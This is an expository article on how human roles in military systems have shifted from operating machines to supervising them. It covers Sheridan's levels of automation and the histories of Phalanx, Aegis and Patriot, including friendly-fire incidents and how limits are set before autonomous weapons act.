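# How the Human Role in Military Systems Is Shifting from Direct Control to Supervision

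## What it means to supervise a machine instead of operating it

Military machines now do much of the detecting, tracking and steering that people once did by hand, and some also fire. The people who supervise these machines set goals and limits for them in advance, watch them, check what they report and intervene when something looks wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, which means directing a computer that runs a process instead of running the process by hand. The idea took shape in the 1960s, in research on controlling machines in space, and engineers have since applied it to power stations, aircraft, factories and weapons.

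A reconnaissance drone can illustrate the difference between operating a machine and supervising it. Suppose a pilot on the ground flies the drone with a stick, watching instruments and a camera picture. Throughout the flight, the pilot decides everything the drone does, down to how steeply to bank in a turn and how much power to add in a climb.

When a drone has an autopilot, the pilot can click a series of points on a map, called waypoints, and the autopilot flies from one to the next. The autopilot handles banking, throttle and crosswind correction, but the pilot still decides the route, the height and when to turn back.

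With more capable software, the operator can state a goal and some limits, such as searching a valley for vehicles while staying above 3,000 metres and returning with a fifth of the fuel left. The software works out the route and changes it if the wind picks up. It may also run the camera and make the first guess at whether an object is a vehicle or a rock. This is a bigger step than moving from stick to waypoints, because the operator hands over some decisions about what the camera shows as well as decisions about flying. The operator still chooses the valley and the limits, judges whether a reported vehicle matters, and can call off the search.

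A decade ago, the move from flying drones with a stick to directing them on a map was well under way, but it had done little to reduce crew sizes. In *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems*, Sibley, Coyne and Morrison (2014), writing from inside the US Navy's research establishment, reported that most drone operations still took three people for one aircraft: a mission commander, a vehicle operator and a payload operator, who ran the sensors. While the drone circled automatically over a target, the vehicle operator might have nothing to do while the payload operator moved the camera constantly. Sibley and colleagues also doubted that an attitude indicator, which shows a pilot whether the wings are level, was useful to someone who flies by waypoints. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts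 on unmanned systems about the next step the US Defense Department had in mind, in which one person would supervise several vehicles and monitor the progress of missions instead of the state of each vehicle and sensor.

### A way around signal delay

The original problem was distance. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained it in *IEEE Spectrum* (1967). A person who works a mechanical arm on the Moon from a desk on Earth sees the result of each movement about 2.6 seconds after making it. Operators cope by moving a little, stopping, waiting for the picture to catch up, and moving again. This "move-and-wait" strategy is accurate, but every move costs one full delay, so the time spent waiting is roughly the number of moves multiplied by the delay. Twenty moves on the Moon cost 52 seconds. For Mars, Ferrell and Sheridan gave a minimum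 delay of 188 seconds, at which the same twenty moves cost more than an hour. (That figure is close to the one-way travel time of a signal when the planets are nearest, so the real wait would be about double.)

Nobody can shorten the delay, but the operator can send fewer commands. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer at the far end to manage part of the task by itself, sensing the results of its own movements and correcting them. The operator would then send a subgoal, such as "grasp the block", instead of commanding a dozen small motions. A second computer, next to the operator, could run a model of the distant arm and show a predicted result before the real one arrived.

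In an early experiment in their laboratory, S. G. McCandlish simulated a remote arm on a computer screen and had practised operators move a block from one hole to another with as few commands as possible. The operators could then choose to use automatic routines for parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, but at first they did not, and the operators got worse at the part of the task they still did by hand. They had used the routines to make the job easier rather than to improve their score. When a routine had bugs, operators kept calling up the display to check that the system was still working.

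Sheridan notes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that supervision also helps when there is no delay, wherever a machine has to react faster than a distant person can, for instance to avoid a collision. This is the reason that matters in air defence, where the speed of the incoming missile determines how quickly the defence must respond.

Sheridan later defined supervisory control as one or more operators "continually programming and receiving information from a computer" that connects to the process through sensors and effectors (devices that act on the world, such as motors, rudders and launchers). "Programming" here covers any kind of instruction. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, separates a strict sense of supervisory control from a broad one. In the strict sense,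 the computer closes a loop: it acts, measures the result and corrects itself, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor, as an autopilot does when it holds a course. In the broad sense, the computer need only condense large amounts of data into a display, or expand a short command into many detailed actions, without checking the results. A program that merges intelligence reports into a list of suggested targets is supervisory control only in the broad sense. The supervisor may have trouble telling the two apart, since in both cases everything the supervisor sees and does passes through the computer.

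### Two computers

Sheridan's standard diagram has two computers between the operator and the process. The human-interactive computer takes the operator's commands, displays information and offers advice. The task-interactive computer runs the process. For the drone, the ground station is the human-interactive computer and the onboard autopilot is the task-interactive one. In normal operation, the operator deals only with the ground station.

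Dividing the work like this lets one ground station serve many autopilots, which makes it conceivable for one person to supervise several drones. It also puts the person two steps away from events. Sheridan and Hennessy accept that a supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant facts even with access to them. They therefore argue that the human-interactive computer should show exactly the information a given decision requires, as clearly as possible, draw attention to failures, and lay out the likely results of the options. They add that if the system does something the operator did not know it could do, and gives no explanation, the operator will take it for a malfunction.

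The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed work and send back summaries. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how capable the subordinates are. The analogy is useful up to a point, but a good subordinate will often question a foolish order, whereas an autopilot will generally fly to a wrong waypoint if someone enters one.

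### Five functions in three loops

What does the supervisor do all day? Sheridan lists five functions, which he found to be much the same across very different systems:

- **Plan:** choose what the system should achieve and by what broad approach.
- **Teach:** put the plan into the computer as instructions, settings and limits.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation, and make small adjustments.
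- **Intervene:** break in when something goes wrong, to give new instructions or take over by hand.
- **Learn:** draw on experience to understand the system better and plan better next time.

These tasks form three nested loops of different lengths. The innermost loop is monitoring, which repeats within seconds. The operator checks the drone's track, sees a small drift, adjusts a setting and checks again. The middle loop runs from intervening back to teaching, because an interrupted machine needs new instructions. If the drone heads for a storm, the operator stops it and gives it a new route. The outer loop runs from learning back to planning and can take weeks. After several searches have missed vehicles under trees, for example, the unit plans its flights for a different hour.

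In military systems, planning and teaching mean setting limits before the machine acts, such as the area a drone may search or the kinds of aircraft a missile battery may fire on. Monitoring includes checking the machine's outputs, especially its reports of what it has detected. Learning becomes tuning when people use its lessons to teach the machine again by changing its software or settings. These functions can overlap, as when an operator who rejects a false identification is both monitoring and intervening.

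Sheridan's later short essay *Automation* lists six functions instead of five, adding diagnosing problems as a separate item between monitoring and intervening. The addition makes sense for weapons, because an operator who sees an airliner's track labeled hostile has to work out whether the label or the aircraft is the problem before acting, and may have only seconds to do so.

A person also does not have to perform all of a given function. In a nuclear power station, as Sheridan and Hennessy describe it, electronics trigger the emergency systems in the most extreme faults, and the operators take the follow-up actions. The operators manage less threatening failures entirely themselves. The designers gave the fastest emergencies to the machine because people are slow, which makes it hard to see the human as the last line of defence.

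### Ten levels of automation, and the loop

How much of a decision has passed to the machine? Sheridan's scale for this goes back to work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Part of its purpose was to counter the common assumption that a system is either manual or automatic with nothing in between. In the later version that Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, adapt for US Army air defence, the levels run as follows:

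1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
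8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer does everything and takes no account of the person.

Approval is level 5, veto is level 6 and full autonomy is level 10. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the operator does not respond. If the operator is distracted, confused or dead, a level 5 weapon does not fire, but a level 6 weapon does. From level 7 upwards, the person has no say before the action, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns about it.

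Military writers more often use three phrases. A human is "in the loop" if the machine needs approval for each action, "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself but a person can stop it, and "out of the loop" if no one approves its actions or can stop them. "In the loop" corresponds to level 5 or to the lower levels, where the person carries out the action. "On the loop" corresponds to level 6. Level 7 is harder to place because it depends on whether the action can be undone. If a drone changes course and reports the change, it can still turn back, so its operator is on the loop in a useful sense, but an operator who learns that a gun has just fired can't undo the shot.

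Both the scale and the phrases are misleading when applied to a whole weapon, because the same system can follow detected objects without human involvement and still need approval to fire. The level can also change during a fight. Sheridan distinguishes sharing control, where the person and computer handle different parts of a task at the same time, from trading control, where one hands the task to the other. Hawley and colleagues give the example of Patriot, the US Army missile system that fired on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. An operator who switches it from semi-automatic to automatic mode against a ballistic missile trades control to the computer, and can take it back.

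Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go further and argue that talk of loops hides what the person does. Their title is modelled on "greenwashing". In humanwashing, a developer mentions a human in the loop, the system sounds safe, and nobody asks what the human can see or change. They trace the confusion to two meanings of "loop". In a control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to actuators, so a person in that loop acts. In an information loop, a person only hears what is going on, as when a colleague promises to "keep you in the loop", and is usually expected to do nothing. People can switch between these meanings without noticing. Developers can also benefit legally from the confusion. The paper notes that some rights under the European Union's data protection rules cover only decisions based *solely* on automated processing,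 so a nominal human may be enough to take a system outside them.

Wilson and colleagues say that decision systems, unlike robots, have no return path and therefore no loop. This geometric part of their argument applies only to some weapons. A gun that senses, aims, fires and corrects its aim does have a loop, and they would not deny it. A program that produces a list of suggested targets does not. With such a program, "in the loop" might describe an officer who studies each entry for an hour or one who clicks through fifty.

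They also cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse. This is a demanding comparison, since a pair can beat the unaided human and still do worse than the AI alone, and accuracy is only one reason to want a person present. But the finding undercuts the assumption that adding a human review must catch errors. Wilson and colleagues would instead ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether their intervention has any effect. The loop phrases cover only part of one of these questions, when a person can intervene.

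### Which tasks go to the machine first

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen sorted human work in control systems into three levels, which Hawley and colleagues use to explain the order in which tasks tend to pass to machines.

Skill-based behaviour, such as holding a sight on a moving target or entering a familiar command, runs smoothly without conscious attention once a person has decided to act. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule that the person could put into words, such as treating an aircraft as friendly if it keeps to the agreed corridor and answers the identification signal correctly. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored rule applies and the person has to reason from an understanding of how things work. The boundaries shift with experience, since a rule that a novice follows step by step may be automatic for a veteran.

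Skill-based tasks are the easiest to automate because they consist of sensing and moving, which engineers can specify exactly. Many rule-based tasks come next, because a programmer can usually code a rule that an operator can state. Designers then have to divide the rules between person and machine, and according to Hawley and colleagues, most of the argument about allocation concerns this division. The drone was automated in the same order. Its autopilot took over banking and throttle control, which are skill-based, and its goal-directed software took over route planning, much of which is rule-based.

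Knowledge-based work stayed with people. Hawley and colleagues wrote that it belonged only to the operator, almost by definition, and quoted a 1997 judgement that machines capable of planning and creative thinking remained rare. That view is now dated, as AI systems plan and solve unfamiliar problems in many fields. Sheridan's account of supervisory control has held up better. He depicted it as a frontier that moves towards tasks that are both more automatic and less predictable as technology improves.

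The order matters for the supervisor because the three levels depend on each other. People build the understanding they need in unfamiliar situations partly by doing routine work. The operators in the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident later told Congress that they had been trying to find the right procedure when none existed. They were looking for a rule when they needed knowledge. A supervisor whose machine handles all the skills and most of the rules has to act mainly in situations like that one.

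### Why the leftovers do not make a job

The oldest advice on dividing work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. It comes from a 1951 report produced under the psychologist Paul Fitts, which compares the strengths of humans and machines in a list of eleven statements. Broadly, people are more flexible than machines but less consistent. The advice worked reasonably well for simple machines.

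The problem comes from comparing people and machines one task at a time. As machines improve, they take over more tasks, and people keep the rest, whether or not those tasks belong together. In 1970, Alphonse Chapanis, who had worked on the 1951 report, took this approach to its limit by proposing to automate everything a machine can do, which Hawley and colleagues summarise as "Let the machine do it". His reasoning was reasonable, since making a machine reliable is often cheaper than making a person reliable. But people are then left with the functions that were too hard or too expensive to automate.

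When software flies the drone, navigates, points the camera and flags vehicles, the operator is left to answer messages from troops on the ground, decide whether a blurred shape is a truck, approve changes of airspace, and take over if the engine fails. Each task is reasonable to ask of a person, but together they make a poor job because doing one gives little help with the others. To handle an engine failure well, the operator needs to know the drone's height, the wind and how the aircraft has been behaving, which a pilot with a stick would have picked up by flying. Hawley and colleagues, following the psychologists Kantowitz and Sorkin, call such a set of tasks *incoherent*. It stops the operator from forming a mental model, a working idea of how the system turns inputs into results. Kantowitz and Sorkin thought this a subtler danger than giving somebody too much or too little to do. A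 designer can measure workload by counting tasks per hour, but no similar count would show that the tasks are incoherent.

Designers also can't always choose which functions to automate. Managers decide in advance that certain functions will be automatic, and some requirements decide the question regardless of whether a person or a machine would do the job better. Hawley and colleagues give the example of launching nuclear missiles, which they think no computer should do without human consent.

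The researcher Nehemiah Jordan objected as early as 1963 that people and machines are not comparable in this way. He argued that designers should treat them as complementary and ask how the two could do a task together. His paper had little effect on practice at the time, and designers still use the list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* defends the list because it meets six criteria for a good scientific theory, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. Meeting those criteria may well explain why the list has lasted, but it does not solve the problem of the leftover tasks, because a list can be right about each task and still give a person a bad job overall.

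One alternative is to let the division of work change with the task, as Patriot's two modes do in a limited way. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman and others in which this kind of adaptive automation led to better performance than a fixed division. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers consider keeping people active in the process even where full automation would, in theory, perform better. They also proposed weighing how reliable the automation is, what happens when it fails, and its effect on the operator's awareness and skills. For the drone, that could mean letting the operator choose the search route even though the software would find a shorter one. The search takes longer, but the operator already knows where the drone is when the engine fails.

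## How ship and air defence were automated, from guns to Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

A missile may reach a ship little more than a minute after anyone could first have seen it, so the crew usually can't accept a slower response to keep operators in practice, as a drone crew searching a valley can. Air defence was therefore among the first military jobs in which machines took over the whole sequence from finding a target to firing on it. The change lasted from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s, and the crews had different work at each stage.

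### From aiming guns to allocating missiles

In the gun era, as Hawley and colleagues describe it, soldiers found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at any that threatened them or whatever they were guarding. Neighbouring crews fired with little coordination, and together they put up a "curtain of steel". A commander's main decision was where to place the guns. Early radar let crews find aircraft farther away and judge their direction better, but each unit still fought largely on its own.

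Long-range bombers changed this in the mid-1950s. Air defenders had to stop nuclear-armed bombers far from their targets, which required missiles, and missiles cost too much to fire in barrages. Defenders now aimed to pick the best-placed battery for each bomber and have it fire one missile, or at most two. They also had to keep the batteries from shooting at friendly fighters that might be chasing the same bombers.

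Whoever assigned targets to the air defence batteries needed a picture of the whole battle, and the US Army built computers to supply it. One of them, Missile Mentor, sent orders, status reports and intelligence between command posts and batteries over electronic data links. Its successor, Missile Minder, also recommended which battery should take which threat, and its operators could let it generate the commands for the air battle automatically. On Sheridan's scale, a computer that recommends an action is at level 4, and one that issues the commands itself is at level 6 or above. An officer at a Missile Minder console could therefore supervise the allocation of targets while soldiers at the batteries still worked their launchers by hand.

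Patriot, which the Army fielded in the early 1980s, put some of this decision logic into the weapon. Its operators could handle more threats at once because the computer made part of the decision about each one. Hawley and colleagues use the researcher Hopkin's description of this change, a move from a tactical to a strategic orientation. Operators went from fighting one aircraft at a time to managing a stock of missiles against a whole raid.

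### How much time the crew has

At sea the pressure to automate was mostly a matter of arithmetic. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a missile that skims the waves stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. From a height of *h* metres, the visible horizon is about 3.57√*h* kilometres away. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, which stretches this to about 4.12√*h*. The missile has a horizon of its own, and the radar can first see the missile when the two horizons meet, so the distances add:

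distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

A radar 16 metres above the water can detect a missile flying 4 metres above it from about 25 kilometres away (4.12 × (√16 + √4)). At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 82 seconds. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a similar speed for the cruise missiles of Yemen's Houthi movement, around 1,100 kilometres per hour, or 306 metres per second. The French Exocet flies lower, at about 6.5 feet (2 metres) according to *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy*, which reduces the distance to 22 kilometres and the time to 74 seconds.

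Raising the radar from 16 metres to 64 on a taller mast would extend the distance only to 41 kilometres, because the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of the radar's height. These distances are best cases, since a radar may not distinguish a small missile from the reflections off the waves as soon as the missile clears the horizon.

Still, 82 seconds is long enough for people to make a decision. Suppose a radar operator takes 15 seconds to notice and check a track, and an officer takes another 15 to authorise firing. The missile is then almost 16 kilometres away. But if no one notices it until it is within detection range of the gun that is the ship's last defence, 30 seconds is too long.

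On most American warships, that gun is Phalanx, an automatic 20-millimetre cannon with its own radar. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the early version typically detects a target at around 6,000 yards, acquires it (the gun's radar settles on it) at 4,600 and opens fire at 2,000. The reference site NavWeaps reports that the 1988 version, Block 1, ranks the first six threats at about 10,000 yards and engages at 4,000. The table converts these ranges into the time left before impact for missiles travelling at 300 and 600 metres per second.

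| Event | Distance | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 600 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile clears the radar horizon | 24.7 km | 82 s | 41 s |
| Block 1 ranks its threats | 9.1 km | 30 s | 15 s |
| Early Phalanx detects | 5.5 km | 18 s | 9 s |
| Early Phalanx acquires | 4.2 km | 14 s | 7 s |
| Block 1 engages | 3.7 km | 12 s | 6 s |
| Early Phalanx opens fire | 1.8 km | 6 s | 3 s |
| Closest a missile may come under the original specification | 0.2 km | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |

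If the early Phalanx is the first to detect the missile, the missile hits 12 seconds before the operator and officer finish their 30-second conversation. The Phalanx itself takes about 3 seconds to react to a new target.

Firing much sooner wouldn't help, because the gun's bullets are effective only to about 1,490 metres. They leave the barrel at 1,113 metres per second and take at least 1.3 seconds to travel that far, while the missile flies another 400 metres towards the gun. A burst fired when the missile is 1,900 metres away therefore meets it at about the bullets' maximum effective range. That distance is close to Naval Gazing's figure of 2,000 yards for opening fire.

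### How Phalanx works

Western navies began looking for defences against anti-ship missiles after missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. In January 1973, the US Navy mounted two of the Army's six-barrelled Vulcan guns on USS *Coontz*. A gunner, who received the range by telephone, aimed one through a sight that calculated how far ahead of the target to point. A radar fire-control system aimed the other. According to NavWeaps, the Navy decided that neither was an effective anti-aircraft weapon and removed both in about 1977.

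Also in 1973, the Navy installed a prototype Phalanx on USS King. The manufacturer, General Dynamics, had set out to make an automated version of the same Army gun system. In 1975, testers fired several kinds of missile at a hulk with a Phalanx aboard, and the gun destroyed all of them before they reached it. At sea on USS Bigelow in 1977, Phalanx exceeded its reliability requirements and picked out small, missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy radar jamming. Production began in 1978, and the first operational gun went aboard the carrier USS Coral Sea in 1980. These trials were good evidence that Phalanx could hit a missile, but weaker evidence of how it would behave around friendly ships and aircraft, which caused its later problems.

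A fact sheet, the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists the functions that the mount combines and that separate systems had usually performed. In order, they work like this:

1. **Search.** A radar in the dome above the gun sweeps the surrounding sea and sky.
2. **Detect.** The radar picks out a moving object and measures its speed from the change in frequency of the echo.
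3. **Evaluate.** The computer compares the object's movement with stored criteria for a threat. It makes no use of identification friend or foe, the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft give when challenged. In the early version, a helicopter's spinning blades could also make it appear to be approaching much faster than it was.
4. **Track.** A second radar follows the target precisely while the mount swings towards it at 100 degrees a second or more, fast enough to turn right round in under two seconds.
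5. **Fire.** The gun fires 50 rounds a second, or 75 in later versions. The radar follows the outgoing bullets as well as the target, and the computer works out how far they will miss by and corrects the aim.
6. **Assess.** The computer checks whether the target is still a threat.
7. **Cease fire.** The gun stops and the search continues. From Block 1 on, the length of the burst depends on the type of target, which saves ammunition.

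The fifth step is supervisory control in Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense, because the machine measures the result of its action and adjusts accordingly. Naval Gazing cites an estimate that this step makes the gun ten times as lethal. It is also the step that a person most clearly could not do, since nobody could watch 50 bullets a second go past a missile and adjust the aim.

### What stays with the crew

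The crew arms the gun and chooses its mode from a panel near the mount or one in the combat information centre, the room from which officers fight the ship. In automatic mode, Phalanx goes through all seven steps unaided. In manual mode, it completes the first four and displays a recommendation to fire, and an operator then fires the gun. Manual mode is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. Automatic mode is close to level 6, since an operator can override it to hold fire or stop firing. Against a subsonic missile, however, the early gun begins firing about 12 seconds after it detects the target. The crew therefore exercises most of its control when it chooses the mode, which may be hours before anything appears on the radar.

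People also load, maintain and test the gun. Early magazines held 989 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of firing, and two sailors needed 10 to 30 minutes to reload. Block 1 cut the reloading time to less than five minutes. Early mounts had a crew of three. Later ones may need only one person at a monitoring console, but at least two more are needed to reload. NavWeaps cites Navy records showing that the guns were available only 72 to 81 per cent of the time from 1997 to 1999. Crews also fire the gun before they need it, to check its calibration. *USS Bainbridge Conducts a CWIS Pre-Action Calibration* (2026), a video from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, shows a destroyer doing this during the Iran war.

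Manual control returned for one kind of target, small boats. After suicide bombers in a small boat attacked USS Cole in 2000, the Navy wanted to use Phalanx against boats as well as missiles. In the current version, Block 1B, an operator finds a boat with an infrared camera, and the gun fires at it under manual control in bursts of up to 50 rounds. Meanwhile the search radar keeps looking for missiles, which the system can still engage automatically. An operator has more time to respond to a boat than to a missile, and a boat is much more likely to be a civilian vessel, such as a fishing boat.

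### Phalanx in use

The first time an enemy hit a ship carrying Phalanx, the gun did not fire. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft launched two Exocets at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf from about 12 miles away, and the missiles took roughly a minute to reach the ship. Both hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart, killing 37 sailors. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account, the crew put Phalanx in standby about a minute before the first impact. A lookout reported an incoming missile to the combat information centre, but nobody passed the report to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons.

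According to Naval Gazing, the crew kept the gun in standby because they feared it would attack something it shouldn't. Soon after the attack, reporters asked whether the crew had avoided automatic mode because the gun could not tell targets apart, but Pentagon officials refused to discuss it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. A gun in standby does not fire, so the choice of mode and the lost report were failures of human procedure. But the crew probably chose standby because of a weakness in the machine, since they would have had less reason to hold Phalanx back if they had trusted it to leave friendly aircraft alone.

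The frigate USS Jarrett had the opposite trouble. On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile towards the battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling an island off Kuwait, and a British destroyer shot it down. Missouri had released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that misleads a missile's radar. Jarrett, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun fired a short burst at the chaff and hit Missouri. The battleship's executive officer estimated that it was hit about four times. The US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* attributes the firing to a malfunction and reports no casualties. Naval Gazing, following the historian Paul Stilwell, says the burst came a few hours later, during another missile alarm, and slightly injured one man.

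"Malfunction" may be too simple a description. Chaff is meant to look like a target on radar, so a gun that selects targets by radar could fire at it with every part in working order. Whether or not anything failed, the gun chose the wrong target and fired without human approval. The crew contributed by leaving it in automatic mode with a friendly ship behind the chaff. Missouri was two or three times as far away as the gun's effective range, but the bullets can carry about 5,500 metres, and they still had enough energy to dent steel when they hit. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that Missouri's own four guns had also gone from standby to automatic during the Silkworm attack but did not fire.

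In June 1996, a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri locked on to an American A-6 attack jet and shot it down. The jet was towing a target in an exercise west of Hawaii. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew picked them up. In October, Japanese investigators attributed the accident to human error, after suspicion had first fallen on the gun. They concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before contacting the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

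Whether the officer could have protected the jet by giving the order later depends on the length of the tow cable, which the two countries disputed. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put it at 2.5 miles and a Japanese official at 100 metres. At the jet's speed of 340 knots (about 175 metres per second), a target on the longer cable would have followed about 23 seconds behind, and a later order could have kept the jet out of danger. With the shorter cable, the gap was about half a second, too short for any officer to separate the two by timing. The finding of human error therefore makes much more sense if the Americans were right. In either case, the machine tracked the wrong object, and the officer's order, which was supposed to be the safeguard, let it fire.

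Phalanx first shot down a hostile anti-ship missile on 30 January 2024, more than 43 years after it entered service. CENTCOM (2024) announced that the destroyer USS Gravely had shot down a cruise missile the Houthis fired towards the Red Sea that night, with no injuries or damage, but did not say which weapon the ship had used. Ziezulewicz (2024) reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* that a senior defence official confirmed it was Phalanx, but declined to say why longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile first. In Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, the former Navy captain Carl Schuster said the missile was travelling at about 600 miles per hour and was probably four seconds from the ship when a burst of two or three seconds destroyed it. At that speed the missile would cover a mile in six seconds, so his estimate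 fits if Phalanx opened fire when it was about a mile away.

Gravely's gun shot down one subsonic missile, as its designers had promised in the 1970s that it could. Public accounts don't establish whether the gun was in automatic mode, who put it there if it was, or whether anyone tried another weapon earlier, so the case doesn't prove that supervision worked. Debris can still endanger a ship after a missile is hit a mile away. Schuster thought about 2 per cent of the debris from a missile like this one might reach the ship, but up to 70 per cent from a supersonic one.

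### Automation at longer range

Aegis, the combat system that links radar, computers and weapons on American cruisers and destroyers, engages the same threats at much longer range. Its development began before that of Phalanx, but Phalanx reached the fleet first (Kunstmann, 2025, *Close-in Weapons Systems*). According to the Los Angeles Times' *SHIELDING U.S. WARSHIPS* (1991), radar could spot an attacking plane at 100 miles, missiles could engage it at 40 to 60, and Phalanx was the last layer of defence, at one mile. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second takes nearly nine minutes to cover 100 miles and three and a half to cover 40.

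An Aegis crew therefore has time for decisions that a Phalanx crew doesn't. Its members watch the tracks, judge which are hostile and authorise engagements. They can also enter doctrine statements, which are rules that set in advance which tracks the system may act on. Judging which tracks are hostile is harder for them than for a Phalanx crew, because many harmless aircraft fly within 100 miles of a warship. The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. More recently, an Aegis cruiser in the Red Sea mistook a US Navy jet for a Houthi missile, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

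An engagement by the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner shows how a crew and a computer can divide the work when it goes well. On the night of 15 June 2025, several unidentified drones were circling the ship off Israel at 7,500 feet when one dropped and accelerated towards it. The crew made a series of evasive turns to see what the drone would do, then treated it as hostile. The combat system fired a missile, which hit the drone less than a mile away and revealed a second close behind, already too near for missiles. The system switched to the ship's 5-inch gun and hit the second drone with its third shot, a few hundred feet from the ship. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026) took this account from an anonymous Navy official, who credited the computer with choosing the gun. It is unclear whether anyone approved that choice. The crew spent its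 time judging whether the first drone was hostile, which the computer could not easily have done, and that left hardly any time for the second.

Patriot crews have minutes to respond to aircraft but far less time to respond to ballistic missiles. In both wars with Iraq, they engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode that operators only monitored. Hawley and colleagues consider those engagements successful but call the number of accompanying friendly-fire engagements unacceptable, especially in 2003.

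### Why close-in defence was accepted early

Phalanx raised less alarm than one might expect of a gun that could pick its own targets, partly because it has a short range, few civilians are usually within that range, and close-in defence leaves no time to ask permission to fire. By 2007 there were about 900 of the guns in 22 navies.

The short range of Phalanx limits the number of things it can mistake for a missile. A circle with a radius of 1,490 metres covers about seven square kilometres, most of it water, and the crew of the ship at its centre can switch the gun off. Mistakes are also less likely because very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship, low over the sea, at nearly the speed of sound. The gun can still mistake a towing aircraft or a cloud of chaff for a missile, but these come from the ship's own side, which can learn to keep them away or change the gun's mode in time.

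A Phalanx gun on land may have many more civilians nearby than one at sea. When the US Army put Phalanx on trailers to protect its bases in Iraq from mortars, solid bullets that missed would have fallen on nearby streets, so the land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air. It still shoots only at incoming shells, which are easy to distinguish from civilian vehicles.

Some weapons roam, such as a drone that flies over a district until its software recognises a vehicle to attack. A search area 20 kilometres on each side covers 400 square kilometres, nearly sixty times the area around the ship, and probably includes roads and villages. Unlike an incoming missile, the vehicle can't be identified by its approach. The software has to recognise it by its appearance, and an army lorry can look a lot like a farmer's.

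The argument from time also fails in most cases. A drone attacking a parked lorry can usually send a picture and wait for an answer, because the lorry isn't going to kill the operator within six seconds. Supporters of such weapons can reply that the enemy may jam the radio link, or that the lorry may drive off while a person is thinking. Both happen, but the result is usually a missed target, whereas waiting on Gravely would have let a missile hit the ship. The argument does hold for a roaming drone that hunts other drones already on their way to a target, provided that whatever it shoots down doesn't fall on a town.

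## Setting the limits before the machine acts

A Phalanx crew makes its main decision when it chooses the gun's mode. Years earlier, an engineer chose how fast and how directly an object must approach to count as a threat. As machines carry out more of an engagement, more of the decision to fire passes to people who choose settings like these and may never see the target.

An engagement is a sequence of steps that includes tracking and identifying targets, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the weapon, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2021). A gunner who did all this by hand could reconsider at any step. When a weapon does it all, people can only make decisions before the sequence starts. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) therefore urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous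 weapon, and to define human judgement across the whole engagement process. That makes sense, but a judgement made early can be out of date by the time the weapon fires.

### What people can set

SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote with the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2020, proposes controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on the environment of use, and human supervision. People mostly have to put the controls on weapon and environment in place before launch. For a drone that hunts vehicles, the settings might look like this:

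| Setting | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Missile launchers only | A crane lorry has a similar outline |
| Area | A box 5 km on each side, behind enemy lines | The front line moves |
| Time window | 15 minutes from entering the box | Traffic returns before the window closes |
| Identification criteria | Software at least 90% confident over several camera frames | Snow or fresh camouflage changes what the camera sees |
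| Number of shots | One | The drone spends it on a decoy |
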